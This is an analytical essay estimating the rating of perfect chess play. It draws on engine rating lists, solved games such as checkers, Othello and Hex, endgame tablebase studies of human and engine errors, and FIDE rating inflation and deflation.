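When so many games are draws, ratings stay close together. An engine that draws 93% of its games and wins the rest scores 53.5%, which puts it only 24 rating points above its opponents. The blog essay *How strong are computer chess players* (2019) made this point earlier. If one engine beats another 12 times, never loses, and draws 123,765 games, their ratings are essentially identical, even if the winner plays perfectly.

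The developers' larger gains and SCCT's flat list are therefore compatible. The choice of openings strongly affects the measured gap between Stockfish 17 and version 14. When the time per side rose from ten seconds to a minute, the gap shrank from 108 points to 72 with balanced openings but stayed at about 165 with unbalanced ones. In a pair of games from an unbalanced opening, a stronger engine can gain by winning with the better side or avoiding a loss with the worse one.

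TCEC now relies on such openings. A contributor to *Chess is a Draw* explained that the top four engines will most likely draw any opening in which the advantage is below half a pawn, so the organisers choose openings where it is above 0.85. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the results of the finals Stockfish has won, and six of them show the trend.

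| Final | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | Houdini | 20 | 78 | 2 |
| 2019 | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 |
| 2020–21 | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| Early 2023 | Leela | 20 | 64 | 16 |
| 2024–25 | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 |
| 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Chessdom reported after the 2025 season that Stockfish was noticeably stronger each season than the last, and that at least six engines could now compete for a place in the final. The falling draw rate therefore seems to reflect the openings rather than engines moving further from perfect play.

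So games from ordinary openings have reached a plateau, several years later than Felten predicted, but games from unbalanced openings show little sign of one. The choice of opening also affects P. A perfect player might be only a few dozen points above Stockfish when games start from the normal position, and well over 191 points above it from openings where the result depends on finding a narrow sequence of correct moves.

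### The range that survives

The estimated rating of perfect play depends on which rating list is used, even if the gap between Stockfish and perfect play is held fixed. The CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines, keeps separate lists for different speeds and for variants that shuffle the starting pieces, such as Fischer random chess and Chess324. The table adds Regan's 191 points to the rating of the leading Stockfish version on each of several lists. The figures come from CCRL (2026), SCCT, Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, and, for the slow list, a 2024 post by Blass in *Chess is a Draw*.

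| List | Version | Rating | Rating + 191 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL slow games, 2024 | Leading engine | under 3,650 | under 3,841 |
| CCRL blitz, May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3,792 | 3,983 |
| SCCT, February 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3,803 | 3,994 |
| CCRL Chess324, September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3,829 | 4,020 |
| CCRL Fischer random, September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 4,093 | 4,284 |

Stockfish 18 rates 264 points higher in Fischer random chess than in Chess324. Both ratings belong to the same program, so the difference doesn't measure how close it is to perfect play. Stockfish 18's Fischer random rating is also close to that of Stockfish 17.1, which *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (13th December)* (2025) listed at 4,081.

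The gap between the slow and blitz lists is odder, since an engine should play better with more time. Blass suggested that buggy engines can narrow the spread of ratings across a whole list by beating strong engines and losing to weak ones too often. Buggy engines also distort ratings near random play.

If Stockfish is top-class, the rating of perfect play in normal chess is between 0 and 191 points above Stockfish's. That means roughly 3,650 to 3,840 on the slow list and 3,800 to 4,000 on the fast ones, or 3,650 to 4,000 across all the lists. These are engine-list ratings, not FIDE ratings. The bottom of the range is secure because Stockfish has reached it and still loses game pairs, while the top is a plausible conjecture. Rutman's estimate of 5,237 and the estimate of 6,870 from search depth both depend on straight-line trends that later results contradict, but no proof rules out a rating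 above 4,000.

The width arises mainly because the lists disagree by about 150 points on the best engine's rating, and because nobody knows how many of the 191 points above it a perfect player would gain. More games between engines could reduce the disagreement between lists. Measuring the gap between the best engine and a perfect player directly would require a perfect opponent, which exists only for positions with very few pieces left.

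## Checking against games where perfect play is known

Computers have worked out perfect play for several games smaller than chess, and for chess positions with few pieces left. In these cases, researchers can compare people and engines with perfect play itself rather than an estimate of it.

### What it means to solve a game

Every position in a game such as chess or checkers has a definite result if neither side makes a mistake. Solving a game means working out that result for the starting position. This is usually done by reasoning backward, as an engine's search does, but starting from the end of the game and skipping irrelevant lines.

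Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, distinguishes four levels of solution.

| Level | What the solution provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The result from the start, perhaps without a way to achieve it | Hex on large boards |
| Weak | A strategy that guarantees this result against any replies | Checkers |
| Semi-strong | Exact results and best moves in every position that can arise while one player plays perfectly and the other plays anything | Othello on a 6×6 board |
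| Strong | Exact results and best moves in every position that legal play can reach | Awari, a seed-sowing game |

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones to connect opposite sides of a board, and a draw is impossible. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could win by placing a stone anywhere and then following that strategy, because an extra stone never hurts. So the first player must have a winning strategy, but on large boards nobody knows what it is.

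A program that follows a weak solution never does worse than the result of perfect play from the starting position. But after an opponent's mistake it may draw a position it could have won, so it is not necessarily a perfect player in the sense used for P. A strong solution shows whether any given move is a mistake.

The range of 3,650 to 4,000 for perfect chess depends on a conjecture about how Stockfish would do against a perfect player. If chess were strongly solved, anyone could instead count Stockfish's errors or have it play against the solution.

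### Human errors in chess endings

Tablebases give the result of perfect play from every chess position with up to seven pieces, kings included. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used them to check human moves in about 200 million amateur games from an online chess server and about a million games from international tournaments. Whenever a game was down to six pieces or fewer, they looked up every legal move.

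A move counted as a blunder if it worsened the result available with best play, for example by turning a win into a draw. The researchers excluded lost positions, where no move can make the result worse. That left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players, whom the paper calls grandmasters.

The paper measures a position's difficulty by the fraction of its legal moves that are blunders, written β. This is also how often a random player would blunder there, so the test has the same bottom reference point as a rating scale. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple formula fits people's results well:

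blunder rate = β / (c × (1 − β) + β)

Here c is how many times likelier a player is to choose any particular sound move than any particular blunder. A random player has c = 1, and for a perfect player c is infinite. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the grandmasters, which gives these rates:

| Legal moves that are blunders | Random player | Amateurs | Grandmasters | Perfect play |
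|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% | 0% |

The amateurs mostly had three minutes each for a whole game, far less than tournament players get, so skill accounts for only part of the gap between the two groups.

Even the amateurs are close to perfect by raw error rate in the easier positions, but the human share is measured in log-odds, so it can't be read from these percentages. In positions where half the moves are blunders, the odds of avoiding a blunder are 1 to 1 for the random player, 15 to 1 for the amateur and 100 to 1 for the grandmaster. On the log-odds scale, the step from amateur to grandmaster is about 70% as long as the step from random player to amateur, although it removes far fewer errors.

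Within each group, the blunder rate fell smoothly as ratings rose and levelled off near the top. A higher rating reduced errors by about the same proportion in easy positions as in hard ones. The difficulty of the position still affected the blunder rate more than the player's rating did. Among amateurs, raising the share of possible moves that were blunders (β) by 20 percentage points increased the error rate by more than a 600-point rating advantage reduced it. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where 90% of possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were.

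To compare the influence of skill and difficulty, Anderson and colleagues trained a program to predict whether an amateur had blundered. Half the decisions in their test set were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information given to the program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| All of these | 75% |

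The figures measure accuracy, not how much of the variation each factor explains. They also understate how much skill matters, because the test positions varied so much in difficulty. Among players facing the same position, predictions from ratings alone were 62% correct.

Small differences per move also add up over a game. Suppose one player errs on 3% of dangerous moves and another on 6%. Over 30 such moves, the more accurate player makes no errors 40% of the time, and the other 16%. This is how a player rated 1800 can beat one rated 1200 almost every time, even though their ratings predict little about any single move.

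In a few common positions, however, stronger players gave up a forced win more often than weaker players did.

### Engine errors in chess and Go endings

*Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, by Haque, Husna and colleagues at the University of Alberta, reports a similar test of Leela Chess Zero. The test used all the non-trivial endings with three or four pieces and a sample of one difficult five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. The sample had 830,716 positions that were not already lost.

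In four-piece positions, a strong version of Leela's neural network, rated 3,062 when combined with search, made 20 to 80 times fewer mistakes than an early version rated 1,717. Adding search removed most, but not all, of the strong network's remaining mistakes. In one position, Leela's top choice was a drawing move until it had run 12,000 simulations, when it switched to a winning move.

Even a small search eliminated every error in positions where the consequences appeared within 35 moves, by the group's rough measure. In the five-piece ending, Leela had more trouble holding draws than converting wins. A follow-up study by Sadmine, Husna and Müller tested both Stockfish and Leela. It focused on difficult positions, such as a stronger piece against a weaker piece plus a pawn, and measured in hundredths of a pawn how much value each wrong move lost.

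Go has no equivalent of a tablebase, because the board fills up instead of emptying. But some late positions split into separate local fights, and a program can solve these one by one and combine the results exactly. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo, the strongest free Go program, on such positions. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo chose a move that gave up a winning position.

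| Test set | Positions | Weak network alone | Strong network alone | Strong network with a small search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published puzzles | 22 | 60.0% | 41.8% | 26.4% |
| Puzzles adapted for the solver | 22 | 64.5% | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| Positions from perfectly played endings | 126 | 21.6% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Parts of one large puzzle | 371 | 4.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

As with people, the error rate depends heavily on the positions. The published puzzles usually have only one or two winning moves, while many positions in the two easier sets have between four and ten. More search did not reliably improve accuracy. With the strong network, it rose at first and then fell as the search grew towards 102,400 visits per move. In one puzzle where KataGo had a forced win, it estimated its winning chances at 30–34% and never found the only winning move.

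The group also played matches from 120 positions that White wins by half a point with perfect play. The exact solver won all 120 as White, while KataGo won 109 and lost 11. Any mistake loses the game when the margin is half a point, so the result doesn't measure KataGo's error rate in whole games, where a strong player is often further ahead.

When Romein and Bal solved awari in 2002, they found that the two top programs, Marvin and Softwari, chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. Husna and Müller recount that people had assumed both programs were almost perfect.

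### Why endings are a poor guide to whole games

In endings where half the available moves are blunders, grandmasters make result-changing errors on 1% of their moves. If they erred that rarely throughout a game, Felten's calculation for engines implies that they would score at least 25% against a perfect opponent, which would put them no more than 191 rating points below perfect play. They would score at least that well against Stockfish, but nobody comes close to doing so in normal games. Grandmasters must therefore make result-changing errors more often when there are more pieces on the board, at least against a strong engine.

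Small endings are a selected sample, because a game reaches six pieces only if neither player has already won or agreed to a draw. Players can also learn many of these positions from textbooks, which is impossible for most middlegames. But some endings require dozens of exact moves when little time is left, so they aren't easier in every respect.

Counting blunders also leaves out pressure, because two drawing moves count as equally good even if one gives the opponent an easy reply and the other a very hard one. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, found that in 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish judges almost exactly level, human results still leaned towards one side after adjusting for ratings, typically by about two percentage points. The lean in one group of accounts largely predicted the lean in another, so it was not just chance. A strong player can gain from many small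 differences of this kind before the game reaches an ending.

### The range in Hex by board size

Hex has the same rules on every board size, so comparing boards can show how size alone affects the range from random to perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this range on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, the largest size on which the program MoHex plays perfectly.

Jones trained about 200 neural networks by having them play themselves, and saved 2,800 snapshots as they improved. Each snapshot played 1,024 games against every other snapshot for the same board. The snapshots ranged from random to perfect play, so they formed the chain of intermediate players needed to rate a random player. The best ones matched MoHex's rating, which Jones set at zero.

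A straight line fitted to the results puts the random player 270 × n − 570 points below perfect play on a board with n cells along each side.

| Board | Cells | Random to perfect play | Points per cell | Random player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 9 | 240 | 27 | 1 in 5 |
| 5×5 | 25 | 780 | 31 | 1 in 90 |
| 7×7 | 49 | 1,320 | 27 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 9×9 | 81 | 1,860 | 23 | 1 in 45,000 |

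The paper's text gives the increase as 500 points per board size, not 270. But an appendix puts the range on the 9×9 board at about 2,000 points, which agrees with the fitted line. At 500 points per size, the range would be over 3,000. The 500 may be a mistake, since the gain from ten times as much training computation is also close to 500 points.

The range from random to perfect play is wider on larger boards because games require more decisions and, as in the counting bounds for chess, a random player has to be lucky more times in a row. The range is between 23 and 32 points per cell on every board Jones tested, although the largest board has nine times as many cells as the smallest.

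All the players came from the same training method, so Muller's objection to chess ladders applies here too, and a different family of players might give different totals. The learning curves do not seem unique to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between training computation and rating in Connect Four and Pentago.

Jones measured the full range from random to perfect play in Hex but tested no people, so the results don't show how much of that range humans cover. On the 3×3 board, anyone could learn to play perfectly in a few minutes. On large boards, computers overtook the best human players only in 2020.

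### Checkers and Marion Tinsley

Checkers, or draughts on an 8×8 board, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play leads to a draw. They calculated the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start until every line of play needed for the proof reached one of them. The work began in 1989 and at one point used more than 200 processors.

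The 2007 solution of checkers is a weak one, so it does not always show how to punish a mistake. But it confirmed what top players had believed for decades, that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. One of those players, the American champion Marion Tinsley, almost never lost. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counts seven losses in thousands of games over the last 45 years of his life. The 2007 paper gives only three losses from 1950 to 1991, so the two counts probably include different kinds of games.

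Two of the seven losses were to Chinook, the program Schaeffer's group was developing. Tinsley won their 14-game match in 1990 with one win and 13 draws. He won the 1992 match with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. He withdrew from the 1994 match because of illness after six games, all draws.

Chinook won two of its 59 match games against Tinsley. If a perfect opponent had beaten him at the same rate and drawn the rest, its rating would have been only about 12 points above his. Chinook was not perfect and probably missed some chances to win. But even if a perfect opponent had won a quarter of the games and drawn the rest, the gap would have been only 89 points. Nobody seems to have checked Tinsley's games move by move against a solution, so how far he fell short of perfect play is unknown.

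His record also makes him look somewhat stronger than he was, because most of his opponents played for a draw, which made him harder to beat. Chinook took more risks and found mistakes that other players had not. Still, Tinsley could judge positions very well. In one of the 1990 games, he told Schaeffer that Chinook would regret its tenth move, and he later wrote that he had seen the win one move afterwards. Chinook would have had to look 60 moves ahead to see that its tenth move lost.

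Even so, human knowledge of checkers had gaps. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes a position that masters had considered a win for White for 97 years, until Chinook disproved this in less than a second.

### Othello

In Othello, players capture lines of each other's discs by enclosing them. The game has about 10²⁸ possible positions, 20 million times as many as checkers. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that perfect play leads to a draw. The proof required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which meant examining about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions.

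Human experts had predicted that perfect play in Othello ends in a draw, but this does not show how often they would draw against a perfect opponent. Nobody seems to have measured how far the best players fall short of perfect play. Takizawa used a database of 61,549 games played between 2001 and 2020 to help choose which positions to solve. A similar program could check the later moves of those games exactly. The early moves would be harder to check because the 2023 solution is only a weak one.

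### Two-player limit poker

Perfect play means something different in poker because the players cannot see each other's cards. A player who always bets good hands and folds bad ones gives away information about their cards. A perfect strategy therefore sometimes bets with a weak hand, and it mixes its actions in proportions that no opponent can profit from in the long run.

In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe a nearly perfect strategy for Texas hold'em with two players and fixed bet sizes, which they first announced in 2015. They call the game "essentially" solved because the strategy still has a small error. This error is its exploitability, the average amount it would lose per hand to an opponent who knew the strategy and always made the best reply. Lecture slides from Swarthmore College give this as less than a thousandth of a big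 blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

To show how little this is, Bowling imagined someone who uses the best possible reply for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. The University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015) reports that even after these roughly 61 million hands, the player could not be certain of being ahead.

Professionals have played strong programs, but not this solution. Polaris, an earlier program, lost to professionals in 2007 and beat them in 2008. According to other slides from Swarthmore College, researchers later found that an opponent that exploited Polaris perfectly could win about a quarter of a big bet per hand. A big bet is larger than a big blind, so this is more than 250 times the limit for the solved strategy and at least a third of the 0.75 big blinds per hand that a player would lose on average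 by always folding.

The professionals who lost to Polaris had not found most of that weakness. Their defeat does not show how far their own play was from perfect, because a player's exploitability depends on what the player would do with every possible hand, and nobody can observe all of that in a person.

A human's average loss to the solved strategy would be easier to measure, although nobody seems to have published it for top professionals. The number of hands needed varies inversely with the square of the loss. If 61 million hands are just enough to detect a loss of a thousandth of a big blind per hand, about 25,000 would be enough to detect one 50 times as large. The result would be in money per hand, so comparing it with an Elo gap would require choosing how many hands count as one game.

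### How size and difficulty change the human share

In a tiny game such as noughts and crosses, an adult can learn perfect play in an afternoon. The champion has no room to improve but is hardly better than someone who has practised a little, so human ability covers a small share of the range from random to perfect play. In a larger game such as checkers, beginners still make many mistakes while the best player may be close to perfect, so the share could be very large. In a game too complex for even the best player to master, the gap between the best player and perfect play can reduce the share again.

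The number of positions does not determine where a game falls in this sequence. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish the size of a game from the difficulty of choosing good moves. Researchers could solve Go-Moku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, despite its large board because good moves are fairly easy to find. Limit poker has fewer possible situations than checkers, but its hidden cards made it harder to solve, and researchers solved it eight years later.

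Chess is much harder to solve than checkers, and Takizawa expects that solving it may require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. Tinsley's checkers record is therefore no evidence that a chess champion also plays close to perfectly.

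## Comparing ratings across years and player pools

Nobody has solved chess, so any estimate of how much of the range from random to perfect play humans cover has to rely on ratings, which come from different decades and from groups of players who rarely play each other. A rating of 2700 in 1975 may not mean the same quality of play as 2700 today, and neither necessarily matches 2700 on an engine list.

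### How points enter and leave a pool

A game between two players with the same K doesn't change the total number of points in the pool. The total changes mainly when people join or quit. Someone who joins at 1400 and quits at 2000 takes away 600 points that opponents lost, while someone who joins at 1800 and quits at 1600 leaves opponents with 200 points they gained.

Suppose nine equally strong players are all rated 1800. A tenth player, just as strong, joins with an initial rating of 1400 after a few bad games, and K is 20 for everyone. The formula predicts that the newcomer will score 0.09 per game against the others, but the true average is 0.5. On average, the newcomer therefore gains 20 × (0.5 − 0.09) = 8.2 points in the first game, and the opponent loses 8.2. The newcomer keeps gaining points on average until all ten ratings are about equal. The ratings always total 9 × 1800 + 1400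 = 17,600 points, so they settle around 1760. The nine established players have each lost about 40 points without playing any worse, which is deflation. If the newcomer had started at 2200, everyone would have settled around 1840, which is inflation.

FIDE's higher K for newcomers reduces this effect. The newcomer gains two points for each point an established player loses, and the ratings settle around 1779. But when two improving juniors play each other, the game adds no points to the pool, even though both are getting stronger.

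Federations also change ratings directly. FIDE gave 100 points to almost all female players in 1987, according to *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026). Howard also reports that Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner who organised events among a small pool of fellow inmates, reached second place on the US list in 1997 with a rating of 2789. A writer who examined Bloodgood's games put his real strength at 2300 at most.

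Changes to the rating rules have smaller effects. FIDE's 400-point rule treats a rating gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400, so a grandmaster with a K-factor of 10 gains 0.8 points for beating even a very weak opponent. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura gained nine points in a month from low-level US tournaments, and FIDE then withdrew the rule for players rated 2650 or more. *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points* (TarjeiJS) lists this as the fourth version of the rule in four years.

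### Deflation in FIDE's pool

In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), Jeff Sonas found that underrated newcomers had distorted FIDE's whole rating list. He compared players' initial ratings with their results in their next 15 games. From 2010 to 2013, players who entered in the 1100s gained an average of 22 points, while those who entered above 2000 lost points, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. From 2015, the most common initial ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and there were too few overrated newcomers to balance the underrated ones. The underrated newcomers took points from their opponents, who became slightly underrated and then took points from their own opponents.

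An underrated player can noticeably lower her opponents' ratings. Regan (2023), in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?*, gives the example of Velpula Sarayu, an Indian junior still rated 1845 after the pandemic interrupted official games. Regan estimated her strength at 2398. Whatever the result, each master who played her ended up about five points lower than if she had been fairly rated. A master who faced a dozen such juniors could lose 50 points or more.

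The loss of points started at the bottom of the list, so ratings fell furthest there and the whole list spread out. Players with a 200-point advantage scored 68%, compared with 76% in FIDE's table. Players rated 1000 scored 19% against players rated 1400, rather than the expected 8%. Sonas measured the effect eight or ten ways and found each time that the real gaps between players rated 1000 to 2000 were about 60% of the published ones.

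Because ratings contain chance error, the higher-rated player in a game is slightly overrated on average. Favourites therefore inevitably score slightly less than the formula predicts, even when nothing else distorts the ratings. Regan found that Sonas's proposed correction would leave a shortfall of about the size this effect explains.

It is less clear how much deflation affected the top players' ratings. Sonas notes that the number of players rated 2200 or more stayed between about 20,000 and 21,000 from 2010 to 2024, while the number of lower-rated players grew enormously. But in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth had already fitted an ordinary population-growth curve to the number of masters, and it levelled off at about 22,250 without any change in what a rating meant. Sonas also found that players rated 2400 to 2799 scored over 95% against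 opponents at least 412 points below them in 2010–11, but only 92.1% in 2022–23. The published gaps had therefore become too wide, but the masters' own ratings had not necessarily fallen.

### The correction of March 2024

On 1 March 2024 FIDE raised the rating of every player below 2000 by

0.40 × (2000 − rating)

FIDE's correction raised a rating of 1000 to 1400, 1500 to 1700 and 1900 to 1940. About 350,000 players gained points, according to Chess.com's *fide adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*. FIDE also raised the rating floor from 1000 to 1400 and began including two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents in each newcomer's first rating, to stop people from starting with ratings that were too low. In Sonas's simulation on games from 2022 and 2023, the correction removed about two-thirds of the excess spread.

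The March 2024 correction makes the measured human band much narrower. Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 was 1,882 points above a player rated 1000 on the old list. On the new list, the same player would be rated 1400, which is 1,482 points below that peak. Neither person's play has changed, so anyone measuring the human band has to state whether the weaker player's rating dates from before or after the correction.

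### Scoring moves with an engine

Game results cannot show whether a whole pool has drifted, because they depend only on differences between players. An independent check is to compare players' moves with the moves a strong engine ranks highest.

The simplest measure is the percentage of moves on which the player chooses the engine's top move, but it counts a move that is almost as good the same as a blunder. Average loss per move distinguishes between the two. It is the engine's evaluation of its best move minus its evaluation of the move played, averaged over many moves and usually given in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). If the best move is worth +0.50 pawns and the player's move +0.20, the loss is 30 centipawns.

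Losing a pawn's worth of advantage matters much less to a player who is already far ahead. People also make larger errors in such positions. Regan, Macieja and Haworth found that strong players' average error was almost twice as large when they were half a pawn ahead as in level positions.

Regan therefore scales the losses by weighting each small change in the evaluation by 1/(1 + |x|), where x is the evaluation in pawns. Adding up the weighted changes gives a logarithm. A one-pawn error that takes a player from level to one pawn behind counts as ln 2 = 0.69, while one that takes a player from five pawns ahead to four counts as ln 6 − ln 5 = 0.18, about a quarter as much. Regan calls the average of these scaled losses the average scaled difference.

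### Inflation since the 1970s

In 1981 Anatoly Karpov led the world with a rating of 2695. In July 2026, according to Howard, 35 players were above 2700. A rating of 2700 no longer puts a player at the very top, but this could be because more people now play that well.

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) compared players with the same rating from different periods. They took games in which both players were rated within about ten points of a round number, such as 2500, and had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate all the reasonable moves in each position. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. They then fitted two numbers to each group's choices, one for how well the players noticed small differences between moves and one for how consistently they avoided bad ones.

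Regan, Macieja and Haworth converted these numbers into intrinsic ratings, which estimate a player's Elo rating from moves alone. They set the scale using the games from 2006–09.

| Official rating | Intrinsic rating, 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

If ratings had inflated, players with the same official rating would have lower intrinsic ratings in the later games. From the first period to the last, the intrinsic ratings in the four rows changed by −20, −19, +29 and +47 points, an average rise of 9. No row fell by more than 20 points, whereas many players believed that ratings had inflated by 100 to 150. Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been little or no inflation, and possibly some deflation.

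The engine was weak by today's standards. Regan and Haworth rated it at about 2650 to 2700 at the search depth they used, no better than the best players in their study. Modern players also memorise openings far beyond the eighth move, which improves their scores even if they think no better at the board. Regan and his co-authors reply that they measure the quality of the moves, wherever those come from. That seems right for this purpose, because preparation helps players win games and so affects official ratings too.

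Intrinsic ratings are only reliable for large samples. Garry Kasparov's was 2813 at the Linares tournament in 1993 and 2481 at the same event a year later.

### Whether the correction worked

Regan expects agreement with the engine and average scaled difference to follow straight lines when plotted against rating, if the ratings are sound. Before 2024, the line for agreement was straight above a rating of 2000 but bent below that. Applying Sonas's correction to the old data made the line nearly straight, which supports his diagnosis with evidence that doesn't depend on game results.

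In his University at Buffalo notes, *CSE702 Week 2+*, Regan reports that in the second half of 2024, agreement with the engine plotted against rating was a straight line, but average scaled difference was curved, perhaps because FIDE had raised the lowest ratings too far. In the January 2025 data, both were straight, and Regan called the correction "in good order". That judgment relies heavily on one month of games. Regan also thinks the rating floor of 1400 is too high, since many rated players make larger errors than the line predicts at 1400.

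The average FIDE rating fell by about one point a month from March 2024 to June 2025, and a Substack article, *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, argues from this that deflation has continued. But the fall could also come from the roughly 3,500 new players who joined each month, because adding players who are weaker than existing members lowers the average even if every rating is accurate.

An earlier article on the same site, *FIDE rating changes*, gives stronger evidence. Players who joined between March and October 2024 averaged 1571. Those who joined in a similar period of 2023 averaged 1331, which FIDE's formula converts to 1599. So newcomers were entering with slightly lower ratings than before, despite the two imaginary draws. The ratings may have been accurate in early 2025, but the cause of the deflation probably remained.

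### Where the fitted lines reach zero error

Extending Regan's lines to zero errors gives an estimated rating for perfect play. The estimates depend heavily on the measure and the data. Those in the table come from Regan's 2023 article, his paper with Macieja and Haworth, and his 2025 University at Buffalo notes.

| Measure | Data | Rating at a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Average scaled difference, straight line | Slow games, July–December 2024 | 3,193 |
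| Average scaled difference, curve | Slow games, January 2025 | about 3,500 |
| Expected error in the intrinsic-rating model | Slow games, 2006–09 | 3,571 |
| Average scaled difference | Chess.com blitz games | above 4,600 |
| Choosing one of the engine's top three moves | Games to 2019, players above 2000 | about 4,000 |
| Agreement with the first choice | Games to 2019, players above 2000 | about 5,400 |

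The blitz figure of 4,600 is on Chess.com's scale. Regan estimates that fast play lowers the quality of moves by over 600 rating points and that Chess.com's ratings are at least 200 points above FIDE's. Subtracting both gives about 3,800. The lowest figure, 3,193, is hard to believe because Carlsen at his peak would score about 14% against perfect play if it were rated that low.

Regan distrusts all these estimates above about 3,100, because the engine used to evaluate the moves plays at only about 3,100 to 3,200 in the limited mode he uses. It therefore marks some of a stronger player's best moves as mistakes. Matching the engine on every move would not be perfect play, since top engines choose the same move as one another only 75–80% of the time.

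*Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) measures losses in expected points per game, so a total loss of 1.0 is equivalent to giving away a win. The best version of Stockfish in the data had an average loss of −0.29, as if it played better than perfectly, because weaker engines had evaluated its moves. Regan's method is therefore good enough to compare people but cannot narrow the range of 3,500 to 4,000 for perfect play.

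### Whether people play better than they used to

If top ratings have risen without inflation, the best players must have improved. Howard reports that the average rating of the top ten rose from the late 1980s and has since levelled off.

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, checked this against 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021. For each year, they compared the moves of the 20 highest-rated players, the 20 best under 20 and the 20 best over 65 with those of Stockfish 16. They left out the first ten moves of each game and everything after the sixtieth.

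The top players improved fairly steadily over the whole period, with their best results in the mid-2000s and mid-2010s. The juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s, when strong engines and the internet reached ordinary homes. Neural-network engines, which arrived in the late 2010s, had no clear effect on the top players. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024), an earlier analysis of 2.8 million moves, had found such an effect, but the larger study did not confirm it.

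Top players' accuracy rose over the same decades as engines became stronger. This doesn't prove that engines caused the improvement, because better access to games and coaching would produce the same pattern. The evidence from Go is stronger. Bilalić and colleagues describe research by Choi and others, who found that the quality of professionals' moves was stable until a free neural-network program appeared in 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. In a related study, Korean players with access to such programs improved significantly, while those without access during military service did not.

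Judging players by an engine may exaggerate their progress, since those who train with engines learn to copy engines' preferences. But the long-term change is too large to be explained by this alone. In Ismail's data on world championship games, Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official champion, lost an average of 1.30 expected points per game through errors, compared with 0.41 for Carlsen.

The choice of year has little effect on where the top of the human range falls. Bobby Fischer peaked at 2785 in 1972, Kasparov at 2851 in 1999 and Carlsen at 2882 in 2014, which is still the record. If ratings from those years are comparable, the top rose by 97 points in 42 years, while the full range from random to perfect play spans several thousand.

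### Ratings from different pools

FIDE, the websites Lichess and Chess.com, and the engine lists all use the same kind of unit, but each sets its own zero point.

Even FIDE's list contains separate pools. Regan points out in University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 3* that if everyone in an isolated country were underrated by 200 points, its ratings would still predict results between its own players, and the error would appear only when they played foreign opponents. *FIDE rating changes* compared FIDE's list with the independent Universal Rating System and found that players from Sri Lanka and India were among the most underrated. The best predictor of a country's error was its proportion of young players.

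If pools differed only in their zero points, adding a constant would convert one rating to another. In practice the size of a point can differ too. Computer Chess Index (2026), an engine rating list, let some of its engines play on Lichess and fitted this rough conversion:

Lichess rating ≈ engine-list rating / 1.8225 + 987

By this formula, a gap of 1,000 points on the engine list is about 550 points on Lichess. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped design Rybka, also wrote in the TalkChess thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* that matches between computers overstate differences on the human scale. This may be because an engine very reliably beats a similar one that searches slightly less deeply, while people's blunders are less predictable.

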